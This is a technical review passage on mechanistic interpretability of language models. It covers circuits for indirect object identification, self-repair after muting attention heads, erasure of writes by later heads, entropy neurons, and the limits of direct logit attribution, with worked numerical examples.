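Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, used a different method to check the path from the heads that detect repetition to the steering heads. They split every weight matrix in GPT-2 small into thousands of simple parts, each of which reads one direction and writes another, without using any information about which heads belonged to the circuit. Parts of a duplicate-detecting head (3.0) and an induction head (5.5) were among the strongest inputs to steering head 8.6. The outputs of 8.6 fed the queries of the name movers and the negative name movers. Deleting one query part and one key part from 8.6 largely removed its attention to the repeated name.

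This evidence, especially the deletion, is useful support for the route, but the researchers already knew which heads to inspect, so it isn't a blind rediscovery. Some parts were also less specific than the explanation needs. For example, one responds to any token that follows a name, but the circuit requires the token that follows "John".

The general route appears in newer models too. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) covers GPT-2 small, medium and large, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. In all six, a small set of directions in the stream at the repeated name and the last word was enough to reverse the answer. In GPT-2 small, removing the directions at the repeated name reduced performance almost to chance, while removing only those at the last word did much less damage. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' account of where the information comes from, but it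 doesn't show that the same kinds of heads carry it in each model.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a negative head in GPT-2 medium, 19.1, that attends to the repeated name and lowers that name's score. This helps the right answer, whereas the head's counterparts in GPT-2 small hurt it. Head 19.1's query also depends on mostly different earlier heads than the queries of the model's other mover heads.

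### The smallest circuits that solve the task

GPT-2 small learned to predict names along with everything else in its training text, so its circuit may be more elaborate than the task requires. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models on the task alone. The models had no feed-forward blocks or normalisation. Each sequence contained three name tokens between two markers, drawn from a vocabulary of six names. For example, the answer to "John Mary John" is "Mary".

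A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 0.5, so it picked out the names present but not which one was repeated. Splitting the same number of parameters between two heads raised accuracy to 100 per cent. Projecting the heads' outputs onto the vocabulary shows that the first head writes roughly the sum of the two names' directions, which raises both names, and the second writes roughly the right name's direction minus the wrong one's. Adding these outputs doubles the right name's direction and cancels the wrong one's. This is only approximate because the second head also writes some of the sum.

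In this model, only the unembedding comes after the heads, so the projection accounts for the whole answer, and no head can steer another or compensate for it. With a second layer, one head can affect another. Adhikari trained a model with one head in each of two layers and removed the first head's output from the second head's query, value and key inputs, one at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100 per cent for the query, 93 per cent for the value and 27 per cent for the key. So even with only two heads, much of the first head's effect on the answer passes through the second, as with the steering heads and name movers in GPT-2 small.

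The tiny models show that the task can be solved much more simply than GPT-2 small solves it, but they don't show that GPT-2 small also contains a simpler solution. There were only 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all of them, so the perfect score doesn't measure how well the models handle new names or longer sentences. The layout was also fixed, and without position information the two-head model's accuracy dropped to about 70 per cent.

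## Compensation by later layers after a head is muted

Muting the three name movers in GPT-2 small lowered its logit difference by only 5 per cent, although these heads wrote more strongly toward the right name than any others. That result comes from one task with templated sentences. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) muted one head at a time to look for the same compensation in ordinary text.

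### Measuring self-repair

They tested seven models: three Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters, GPT-2 small, medium and large, and Llama 7B. For most of the models, they used a million tokens of text from the Pile. At each token, they recorded a head's direct effect on the correct next token, relative to the average over the vocabulary. They then replaced the head's output with its output on an unrelated passage from the Pile and recorded how much the correct token's logit changed.

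Self-repair is the part of this change that the head's own direct effect does not account for:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta z - \Delta \mathrm{DE}$$

Here $\Delta z$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta \mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit. Its output on an unrelated passage usually adds almost nothing, so replacing the original output with that one makes $\Delta \mathrm{DE}$ about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If it falls by 0.8, self-repair is −0.3, which Rushing and Nanda call breakage.

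Because most heads matter on only a few tokens, Rushing and Nanda also averaged each head's self-repair over the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was highest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, while early layers tended to show breakage.

### How much comes back

On average the repair was incomplete, since muting a repaired head still lowered the correct token's logit. Rushing and Nanda give no single percentage, and they say their results rule out any simple claim such as 70 per cent self-repair for all late heads. Percentages are also unreliable when a head's direct effect is small. If that effect is 0.01 on some token and the logit shifts by 0.3 for other reasons, the calculated self-repair is about 3,000 per cent, and a few such tokens can dominate an average.

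For four hand-picked heads in Pythia-410M, Rushing and Nanda plotted the direct effect against the change in logit on 5,000 individual tokens. Two of the heads showed repair on average, but the amount varied widely between tokens. On some tokens the repair exceeded the direct effect, so the correct token's logit rose after they muted a head that had been promoting it. Another head, 20.14, had large direct effects on some tokens, but these had no clear relation to the change in logit. The paper doesn't report how often repair overshoots across all heads, and four hand-picked heads are not enough to estimate a rate. Some of the variation probably comes from the replacement passages, which bring in unrelated content.

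### The final normalisation

Heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed self-repair. This seems odd at first because Pythia's attention heads and feed-forward block work in parallel within each layer, so only the final normalisation comes between a last-layer head and the unembedding.

That step is enough. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 4, of which the head supplies 1. Muting the head leaves 3. But the stream has also become smaller, and the normalisation divides by its spread. If the spread falls by 10 per cent, the remaining 3 becomes 3 / 0.9 = 3.33. The measured drop is 0.67 instead of 1, so a third of the head's contribution seems to have come back, although no other component changed its output. In general, with spread $s$ before muting and $s'$ after it,

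$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right) z + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta \mathrm{DE}$$

In the example this gives 0.44 − 1.11 = −0.67. The first term enlarges the original logit and the second enlarges the loss. The net effect is repair as long as the other components together still raise the token's logit.

Muting a head tends to reduce the spread because the head's output often points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, especially when many components are promoting the same token. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was highest, the spread fell on 91 per cent of tokens when the head's output was replaced with output from other text, 99 per cent when it was replaced with an average, and 100 per cent when it was set to zero. Most changes were a few per cent, well below the 10 per cent in the example. They still matter because a ratio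 of 1.02 widens a 10-logit lead by 0.2, and a direct effect above 1 is already large for a head.

Rescaling multiplies every token's logit, apart from the constant $b_w$, by the same factor. It can therefore reverse part of the drop in a token's logit but almost never restores the token's rank, so a study that measured muting by rank displacement would barely detect this kind of compensation.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. They capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to get this figure, and they treat it only as a rough indication. They also describe the 30 per cent as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head has a direct effect of 1 and self-repair restores 0.6, then 30 per cent of the direct effect is 0.3, but 30 per cent of the self-repair is 0.18.

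Two later studies found a smaller role for normalisation. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation divisors at their original values in the name task, the backup heads kept about 80 per cent of their increase in importance. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked to rescaling. They replaced a neuron's activation with its value on a matching statement. Unlike deleting a component's output, this does not necessarily shrink the residual stream.

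### Neurons that oppose a head's write

Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's logit, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7, leaving a net gain of 0.3. When the head is muted, the neuron no longer subtracts anything, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The formula counts the 0.7 difference as self-repair, although the neuron has only stopped its usual subtraction. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small have a similar effect.

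To find such neurons, they muted head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, which sits just before the last feed-forward block, and kept the 2 per cent of tokens where that block repaired the most. On each token they picked the neuron that made the largest repair. This neuron typically lowered the correct token's logit, but lowered it less after the head was muted. The block as a whole usually raised that logit, so projecting the entire block onto the vocabulary would have hidden the neuron's opposing effect.

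A few neurons often account for much of the repair. Each block in Llama 7B has 11,008 neurons, yet on more than 40 per cent of the tokens examined, the top neuron made up for at least 10 per cent of a late head's direct effect. The neurons involved change from one text to the next. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

Rushing and Nanda also estimate that about 40 per cent of the last block's neurons shift slightly when a head is muted, in directions that largely cancel out. The repairs made by the top few neurons can therefore add up to more than the total repair, so it is hard to say what share of the total they explain.

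### The Hydra effect

In an earlier study, *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) muted entire attention layers and found more regular compensation. They gave a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and tracked the logit of the model's top-ranked token. To mute a layer, they replaced its output with its output on other prompts, using 15 replacements for each.

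For most prompts and layers, muting a layer lowered the answer's logit by less than the layer's projection. In the paper's examples, muting one attention layer made a single later attention layer raise the answer's logit more, while the other attention layers barely changed. The paper named this response after the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Late feed-forward layers that had been lowering the answer's logit also lowered it less.

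In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. At layer 23, a linear fit between direct effect and compensation explained 92 per cent of the variation between prompts. Nearly all the compensation at that depth came from feed-forward layers that suppressed the answer less, so the comparison to growing new heads describes only part of the effect.

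Rushing and Nanda expected muting single heads to give cleaner results than muting entire layers, but it did not. The regularity in Chinchilla may be partly due to the prompts, which all have a similar form and require a fact as the answer.

### Compensation in models of different sizes

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent measurements in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, which returns to the name task with six Pythia models. In each model, they zeroed enough of the heads that promote the right name to remove about 0.8 from the logit difference. They then divided the compensation exactly among its sources, averaging over 2,000 prompts. One source, "less suppression", covers two heads in each model that lower the logit of a name the model is about to predict.

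| Model | Removed | Less suppression | Other heads | Feed-forward blocks | Normalisation | Remaining drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

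A negative remaining drop means that the model's preference for the right name was stronger after muting than before. The three smaller models each restored more than they had lost on average, between 104 and 128 per cent. The 2.8B model restored 46 per cent and the two largest 32 per cent each.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues conclude that larger models compensate less. Their figures look more like a single drop between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters than a steady decline, and with only one trained model of each size, chance differences between training runs could contribute. The compensation came mainly from weaker suppression of the answer in the smallest model (410M), but almost entirely from other heads in the next two. The paper's explanation, that small models suppress the answer more to begin with and so have more suppression to release, fits the 410M model but not the other two.

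In the larger models, some responses are strong even though the net change is small. In the 12B model, the other heads' combined contribution rose by only 0.07. But when the researchers held 34 of the responding heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.30. Later components may pass on those heads' responses, and opposing changes elsewhere may cancel them in the sum.

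These results show that a restoration rate measured on one model may not hold for another, even within the same family. They don't contradict the 70 per cent restoration rate found in Chinchilla, since the tasks and muting methods differ.

### Did the model learn to repair itself?

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads might result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be necessary for it. They conjectured that training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would favor networks that can compensate. None of these studies tested this idea. Without some such benefit, it is hard to see why a model would use parameters to compensate for damage that never occurs in normal use.

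Part of the compensation clearly comes from mechanisms that operate whether or not a head is muted. The normalisation would rescale any stream that became smaller, and a neuron that opposes an earlier component's output will oppose it less when that output is missing. Ahmad and colleagues found such standing opposition in the name task and again in models judging statements true or false. In each of these models, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. When the researchers weakened those neurons' signal, 68 of 81 later neurons and other small components responded roughly in proportion, and 52 of the 68 worked against the signal.

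Such opposition is common in ordinary runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the directions in which neighbouring layers write. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer partly reversed what the previous layer had written, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. In the OLMo 7B model, this pattern was absent after 5 per cent of training and visible after 21 per cent, so the model learned it. When they doubled what a layer wrote, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often wrote in the missing direction. However, GPT-2 compensates for muted heads without showing this pattern between neighbouring layers, so the pattern cannot fully explain compensation.

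Rushing and Nanda suggest a broader explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, which says that the stream holds a draft of the answer and many layers each reduce whatever error remains. If an early head has already moved "Mary" to the output, a later head that could do so doesn't need to. If the early head is muted, the later head moves "Mary" instead. In support, they fed one GPT-2 medium head's own output back into its input and found that its direct effect fell, as expected if the head does less when its contribution is already present. However, later layers do not seem to compensate for muted induction heads or heads that attend to the previous token, which counts against the hypothesis, though Rushing and Nanda call this evidence anecdotal.

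The evidence so far suggests that compensation is a by-product of training. The suppressing neurons, the spare name-copying heads and the opposition between layers all emerged in training, and all of them have functions in an undamaged model. No experiment has shown that training selected them for their response to damage. Compensation also occurs when heads are degraded rather than deleted. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues also stored the weights of ten heads in the 410M model at very low precision, using deliberately poor settings. The heads kept running, but their direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, while the output fell by only 0.54.

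### Reading a small drop

As with the name movers, a small drop after muting does not show that a head contributed nothing, because later components may have replaced its contribution or stopped cancelling it. For the same reasons, a large projection does not predict a large drop. Muting can also do a lot of damage when projections are close to zero, as it did for the early attention layers of Chinchilla, because later layers used what those layers wrote.

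Rushing and Nanda think compensation is a less serious problem for researchers who only want to know which heads belong to a circuit. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so a head that loses half its apparent effect will still stand out. The argument fails for borderline heads and for tasks where compensation is complete.

### What a different replacement can fix

Zero is the riskiest replacement because it shrinks the stream and can also reverse or strengthen the signal it was meant to remove. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. The midpoint, 4, favors neither. Setting the neuron to 0 on the true statement moves it past the false value, which adds a strong "false" signal instead of removing the "true" one. On the false statement, setting it to 0 doubles the "false" signal, because 0 is twice as far from the midpoint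 as 2 is.

An average of 4 would work for that pair. For another pair with activations of 6 and 5, the midpoint is 5.5, and an average of 4 again lies well past the false value of 5. Ahmad and colleagues measured this unevenness in the name task. Replacing a head's output with its value on random text has a similar problem, because the text determines the size and direction of the change, which the experimenter can control better with a matched prompt.

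The two directions of patching also agree better when the prompts match more closely, as in the name task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the distance a patch moves the activations limits the interaction between the patched component and the rest of the model. In GPT-2 small, the correlation between the two directions' rankings of heads reached 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural.

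Later components respond to the muting whatever replaces the head's output. Wang and colleagues replaced it with averages, while McGrath and colleagues, like Rushing and Nanda, used outputs from other text, and all of them found compensation. Freezing the normalisation removes one source of compensation. Freezing every later component removes all sources, but leaves only the head's direct effect, which the projection had already estimated.

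### Muting heads in groups

Muting heads together can reveal components that compensate for each other. In the name task, Gong and colleagues found that muting the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Studies of heads that retrieve answers from long documents also mute those heads in groups.

Choosing the group is difficult because GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 trios. Gong and colleagues' method, which recovered the backup heads by first removing the name movers, avoids this search but needs a known set of heads to start from. In 12 tests covering four kinds of head, the average rank correlation between the method's score and the repair each head provided was only 0.12, so the score predicts repair poorly outside the best-studied case.

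Another approach is to mute many random groups of heads. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, asked models to name the main object in a photograph and blocked individual heads from reading the image. In 80 per cent of cases with LLaVA-1.5 7B, no single head accounted for more than 5 per cent of the change in the answer's logit. They then blocked many different sets of heads and fitted a linear regression that gave each head one weight. In all ten models tested, the regression explained on average more than 77 per cent of the variance in the logit. It also showed redundancy, since preserving most of the answer's logit took far fewer heads than they had to block to remove most of it, and this gap grew with model size. However, each head's weight is an average over many combinations, and it cannot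 show that two heads are interchangeable.

Heads outside a muted group can still compensate, and muting a larger group takes the model further from its usual states. Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that the total damage includes an interaction term for every pair and larger subset of the group, so it cannot be divided cleanly among the members. Muting a group can also hide damage when some of its heads work against the answer, as in the test that patched every head in GPT-2 small. Comparing the result with that of muting random groups of the same size at least shows whether the damage is specific to the chosen heads.

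Some tasks may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports removing the whole circuit that four models used to tell living from non-living things, then searching what was left for another. The second search found almost nothing that could do the task, though it could have missed a backup spread thinly over many components.

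## Writes that are later erased, and writes the projection cannot see

When a head has a large projection but muting it changes little, other components may be compensating for the muting, or later heads may erase most of what the head writes in every ordinary run. In the second case the projection is a false positive, because it suggests that the head promotes a word whose score the head hardly affects. The opposite error occurs when a component writes in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. Its projection is close to zero for every word, yet it changes the model's probabilities.

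### One early head and the six heads that remove its write

A transformer's heads and neurons can together produce far more separate signals than the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues speculated that some components free up space by erasing what earlier ones wrote. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024) found heads that do this in GELU-4L, a GPT-2-style model with four layers, eight heads per layer and a 512-dimensional residual stream.

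To follow a write through the model they used the projection ratio:

$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

Here $b$ is the head's write. If $a$ is the stream at some later layer, a ratio of 1 means the write is still fully present and 0 means it is gone. If $a$ is another component's write, a negative ratio means that component partly cancels the head's write.

On 300 samples of training text, the write of head 0.2 (layer 0, head 2) kept a ratio of about 1 through layer 1, but the ratio fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer had consistently negative ratios, and together they removed a median of 90.7 per cent of the write. In a quarter of cases they removed less than 70 per cent, and in another quarter they overshot, removing more than 112 per cent.

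The six heads might write in the opposite direction to head 0.2 even without reading its write. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted head 0.2's write from the six heads' value inputs, which feed their OV circuits, and left it in place everywhere else. The six heads' ratios went close to zero, and the ratio in the stream after layer 2's attention was 0.91 instead of 0.12. They estimate that about 85 per cent of the erasure in layer 2 depends on this input. The ratio still fell after layer 2 in this run, so later components seem to erase the write too. None of the experiments tests what the model uses the write for before it is erased.

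### How the scores cancel

Suppose that on the prompt "The capital of France is", an early head adds 1.20 to the logit difference between "Paris" and "London". Six later heads read that head's output, and each subtracts 0.18 from the difference. The rest of the model adds 1.88.

| Source | Intact model | Early head muted |
|---|---|---|
| Early head | 1.20 | 0 |
| Six later heads together | −1.08 | 0 |
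| Everything else | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| Logit difference | 2.00 | 1.88 |

The early head's projection is 1.20, but muting it lowers the "Paris" logit by only 0.12. The other 1.08 is the kind of self-repair that Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. In a list of heads sorted by projection, the early head would rank near the top, while the six erasers, at −0.18 each, would be easy to overlook. An eraser that also promotes "Paris" is even harder to spot. If it removes 0.18 and adds 0.25, its projection is 0.07 and it looks like a weak promoter.

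Janiak and colleagues got around this by projecting only the part of the six heads' output that came from head 0.2. They isolated it by subtracting the heads' output in the altered run from their output in the normal one. At every position in 30 samples, they compared this part's contribution to the logit difference between the model's top two predictions with head 0.2's own contribution. The correlation was −0.70. For each logit that head 0.2 appeared to add, the six heads removed about 0.61. That is less than 90.7 per cent, but the logit difference between two words depends on a single direction, and the heads need not remove the write evenly in every direction.

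### Prompts on which the projection misleads

The researchers next looked for words whose unembedding columns line up with head 0.2's write, and built prompts that naturally end in those words. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model's logit for "bottom" was 1.07 higher than for "top". After "I went to university at Michigan", its logit for "State" was 1.89 higher than for "University". The natural endings of the other two prompts were "Church" and the double underscore that begins some Python method names. Judging by the projection, head 0.2 seemed to contribute to the correct prediction on all four prompts.

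They then fed head 0.2 unrelated text of the same length, 300 times for each prompt, and its projection hardly changed. It favoured "bottom" over "top" whatever the text was about. The same test greatly changed the scores of four other heads, which were chosen for their high projections on these prompts.

The paper concludes that head 0.2 does not directly contribute to these predictions. This conclusion needs the evidence of erasure as well as the replacement test, because a head that always writes the same vector can still tilt the output towards "bottom" if nothing removes that vector. The prompts were built to suit this head, so they show that the error can happen, but not how often it would occur in an ordinary analysis.

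### Cancellation in larger models

Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one very small model. None of the later studies covered here identified which heads erase a given head's write in a large model, but several found related behaviour.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared each layer's write with the stream it joins, using ten maths problems and Llama 3.1 70B. After the first few layers, writes in the first half of the model mostly opposed the stream. From around the middle, they mostly strengthened what was already there. This pattern is consistent with widespread erasure, as is Patrawala and colleagues' finding that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other. But the measure compares a layer with the whole stream, so it cannot identify which earlier layer's write is being removed. A layer that only shrank the stream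 evenly would get the same score as one that erased a particular write. Csordás and colleagues also caution that the measure misses any new information a layer writes while erasing.

Large scores that cancel are common. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) split 18 models into single neurons and single attention channels (64 to a head in the model he worked with most). The contributions against the predicted word had a median total of seven times the net contribution. For a net of 10 logits, that means about 80 logits pushing the word up and 70 pushing it down. When he removed the largest contributors from his own GPT-2-sized model, the word's logit fell by only 42 to 50 per cent of what their projections predicted. Oskin attributes the shortfall to self-repair, though erasers left with nothing to erase would produce the same figure. The sevenfold ratio doesn't show erasure either,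 since tens of thousands of small contributions can cancel without any component responding to another.

*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) describes a clearer case of removal. In the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, the feed-forward block of layer 3 writes a very large vector at the first token of the text. The vector stays there until the last few layers, where feed-forward blocks and attention heads together erase it. So heads do help erase a write in a model of this size, although the write itself did not come from a head. Its projection would not have misled anyone as head 0.2's did, because almost all of the vector lies in directions that barely affect the unembedding's output.

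### Neurons that change confidence through the normalisation

Such directions exist because an unembedding matrix makes the logits more sensitive to some directions in the stream than to others. Singular value decomposition splits the stream's space into perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, which measures how strongly a write along that direction affects the logits. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 directions, the values drop sharply to nearly zero at about the 755th, so a write along the last dozen directions barely changes any logit.

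In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied six neurons in GPT-2 small's last feed-forward block that write almost entirely in those directions. Earlier researchers had called such neurons entropy neurons. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over words, so high entropy means low confidence. The neurons' output weights are unusually large even though weight decay discourages large weights, which suggested that the neurons do something useful that their projections don't show.

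They work through the final normalisation. Muting a head tends to shrink the stream and so enlarge the logits, whereas these neurons lengthen the stream and shrink the logits. If the spread $s$ rises from 20 to 25, every logit shrinks to 0.8 of its size, apart from the constant $b_w$. With three candidate words and no such constants, the result would be:

| Word | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
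|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 5.0 | 86.7% | 4.0 | 80.5% |
| "the" | 3.0 | 11.7% | 2.4 | 16.2% |
| "London" | 1.0 | 1.6% | 0.8 | 3.3% |

The token order stays the same, but entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.58 nats. The projection holds $s$ constant, so it attributes none of this change to the neuron. Rank displacement doesn't capture the change either.

To measure this route, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once normally and once with the normalisation's divisor held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the model's loss changed by about the same amount both times. For the entropy neurons, holding the divisor removed much of the change. In the strongest examples, the normalisation accounted for about 80 per cent of the effect in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 per cent in the Pythia and Gemma models tested.

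Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, confirmed this by replacing the LayerNorm divisors in GPT-2 models with fixed numbers, one normalisation step at a time, and fine-tuning the models to adapt. Replacing the activation of any of the three strongest entropy neurons with its average raised the loss in the original GPT-2 medium but made no difference in the altered model. Fine-tuning alone weakened the neurons but did not disable them.

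### Induction heads and the confidence they lower

Induction heads let the model continue repeated text, so their projections would normally show them promoting the word to be copied. Stolfo and colleagues found that these heads also activate entropy neurons, which lowers the model's confidence in its prediction.

When GPT-2 small was given 100 tokens of web text followed by the same 100 tokens again, it became much more confident in the second half. The activation of neuron 11.2378 also rose there. Stopping it from exceeding its first-half average cut the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70 per cent, so the neuron had been making the model much less certain. In ordinary web text that repeated a six-token phrase, the reduction was up to 20 per cent. Suppressing two of the other entropy neurons slightly raised entropy, so not all entropy neurons make the model less certain.

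Lower confidence in the copied word raises the loss slightly when the word is right and reduces it much more when the word is wrong. On general web text, neuron 11.2378 slightly raised the loss on correct predictions and prevented very large losses on confident mistakes.

To test the link with induction heads, the researchers forced three of them to attend only to the first token, as heads often do when they have nothing to copy. Doing this to head 5.1 alone cut the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4. Doing it to all three brought the activation close to its level in unrepeated text, while doing it to randomly chosen heads had little effect. But replacing head 5.1's output with its average over repeated text only lowered the activation to about 8. The neuron therefore responds mostly to a general sign that text is repeating, not to the identity of the copied word.

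For five of the six neurons, the induction heads' writes had no strong direct effect on the neuron's activation and often pushed it in the wrong direction. Head 11.8 and the feed-forward blocks of layers 8 to 10 had strong direct effects and may relay the induction heads' signal. An induction head's effect on confidence therefore passes through intermediate components, then a neuron, then the normalisation, and the head's projection includes none of these steps.

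This link also appears in larger models doing more realistic work. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, studied models of 4 to 13 billion parameters that answer questions from supplied documents. On correct answers with strong copying, muting the five strongest induction heads raised entropy, so overall these heads make the model more confident. In the three models where they checked, muting the heads also reduced the activity of the entropy neurons, and muting those neurons lowered entropy. Muting random heads or neurons did much less. The experiments establish each link separately but don't measure how much the heads reduce confidence through the neurons. *Context Copying Modulation* raises the possibility that entropy neurons also regulate copying itself.

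### Can heads write where the projection is blind?

An attention head could in principle do what entropy neurons do. Cancedda examined the output matrices of Llama 2 70B and found heads whose weights allow them to write into the weakest 5 per cent of the unembedding's directions, which he calls the dark subspace. Like Dar and colleagues' weight tables, this shows only what the heads could write.

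He proposed that the subspace mainly gives attention heads a harmless target when they have nothing to copy. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it has to attend somewhere, and the large dark vector at the first token serves this purpose. When he swapped the dark part of the stream between different texts in Llama 2 13B, leaving the first token alone, the model's average loss showed no special dependence on that part.

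*What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) later found that models also use the dark part of the stream for copying. It too left the first token alone, but it tested copying separately from general prediction. The models read 64 random tokens and then the same 64 again, while the researchers swapped the dark part between sequences over four layers at a time. In Qwen3 8B, this cut copying accuracy almost to zero across a wide range of early and middle layers. Swapping medium-strength directions, matched to damage ordinary prediction equally, left copying largely intact. Swapping the dark part reduced copying accuracy less in Llama 3.1 8B.

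The same contrast appeared with passages that contradict well-known facts. Qwen favoured the passage's answer in 88 per cent of cases. Shuffling the dark part between positions in layers 20 to 23 lowered this to 22 per cent, while the matched control lowered it only to 81. Accuracy on questions about facts the model had memorised fell by at most two percentage points. Llama favoured the passage's answer in 83 per cent of cases before the shuffle and 65 per cent after it.

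These results need not contradict Cancedda's, because copying may account for too little of ordinary text to change the average loss much. They also point to a different mechanism from that of the entropy neurons. The swaps did not change the stream's length, so later components were probably reading the dark content. Heads are likely to be involved, since only attention carries information between positions. But the experiments altered the whole stream and did not show which heads write or read the dark content.

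There is more direct evidence that projections of ordinary heads omit the normalisation. For each head in GPT-2 small, Baroni and colleagues subtracted the write from the final stream, recalculated the normalisation and recorded the change in the correct token's logit. They count the normalisation's response as part of the direct effect, whereas Stolfo and colleagues leave it out. The head projection's error averaged 49 per cent of the typical size of this change, with a wide confidence interval of 30 to 66. The error was zero in the model without normalisation. Some of the 49 per cent may be harmless, because the study used raw logits and part of the change may have been common to every word. The result also does not show that heads use the normalisation as entropy neurons do, since removing almost any write alters the spread.

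### Checking a projection

You can look for erasure using only the stored vectors from one run, by computing the projection ratio between the head's write and the stream after each later layer. If the ratio falls towards zero, you can estimate how much of the write reaches the output by finding the later components with negative ratios and adding their projections to the head's. In the worked example this gives 1.20 − 1.08 = 0.12, a much better estimate than 1.20.

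The next step is to remove the write from the suspected erasers' value inputs and project their outputs again. If the −1.08 vanishes, the erasers were responding to the write. If it stays, they lower the score for "Paris" for some other reason, and the two scores cancel by coincidence. Replacing the write with zero makes sense here, despite the usual objections, because a head like 0.2 writes much the same thing on every prompt. Swapping in its average would leave the write in place, so the erasers' outputs would stay much the same.

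Janiak and colleagues also advise testing prompts with different correct answers. A fixed bias towards "bottom" appears to help when the correct answer is "bottom" and to hurt when it is "top", so averaging over both kinds of prompt tends to cancel it out.

Muting the head in three separate runs can reveal effects that the projection cannot see. The first run holds all later components and the final divisor at their original values, which reproduces the projection if the head's output is replaced with zero. The second lets the divisor change, and the third lets the later components respond too. Any difference between the first two results comes from the normalisation, and any difference between the last two comes from later components, including any erasers. Recording the entropy as well as the scores in each run shows changes in confidence, which rescaling can cause without changing any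 ranks.

Oskin recommends scoring with the logit difference between the target and its strongest rival. In some of the models he tested, using this difference instead of the raw logit changed whether a removal appeared to help or hurt up to 45 per cent of the time. Rescaling still changes the size of the difference, so scoring with the difference does not replace the run with a fixed divisor.

The last step is to measure how much of the write lies in the dark subspace. If $P$ is the projection onto the weakest 5 per cent of the unembedding's directions, the share is $\lVert P a_h\rVert / \lVert a_h\rVert$. A random vector would score about 0.22, the square root of 0.05. If a head scored 0.9, only 19 per cent of its write's squared length would lie outside that subspace, and its list of promoted words would describe little more than that 19 per cent.

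## The same head on narrow prompts and on ordinary text

Researchers named most of the heads described so far for their behavior on a narrow set of prompts. Wang and colleagues called three heads in GPT-2 small "name movers" because of what they did in 15 sentence templates, which doesn't establish what the same heads do in a recipe or a court ruling. A head may follow a more general rule that also covers the task, or it may do several unrelated jobs, only one of which the task requires.

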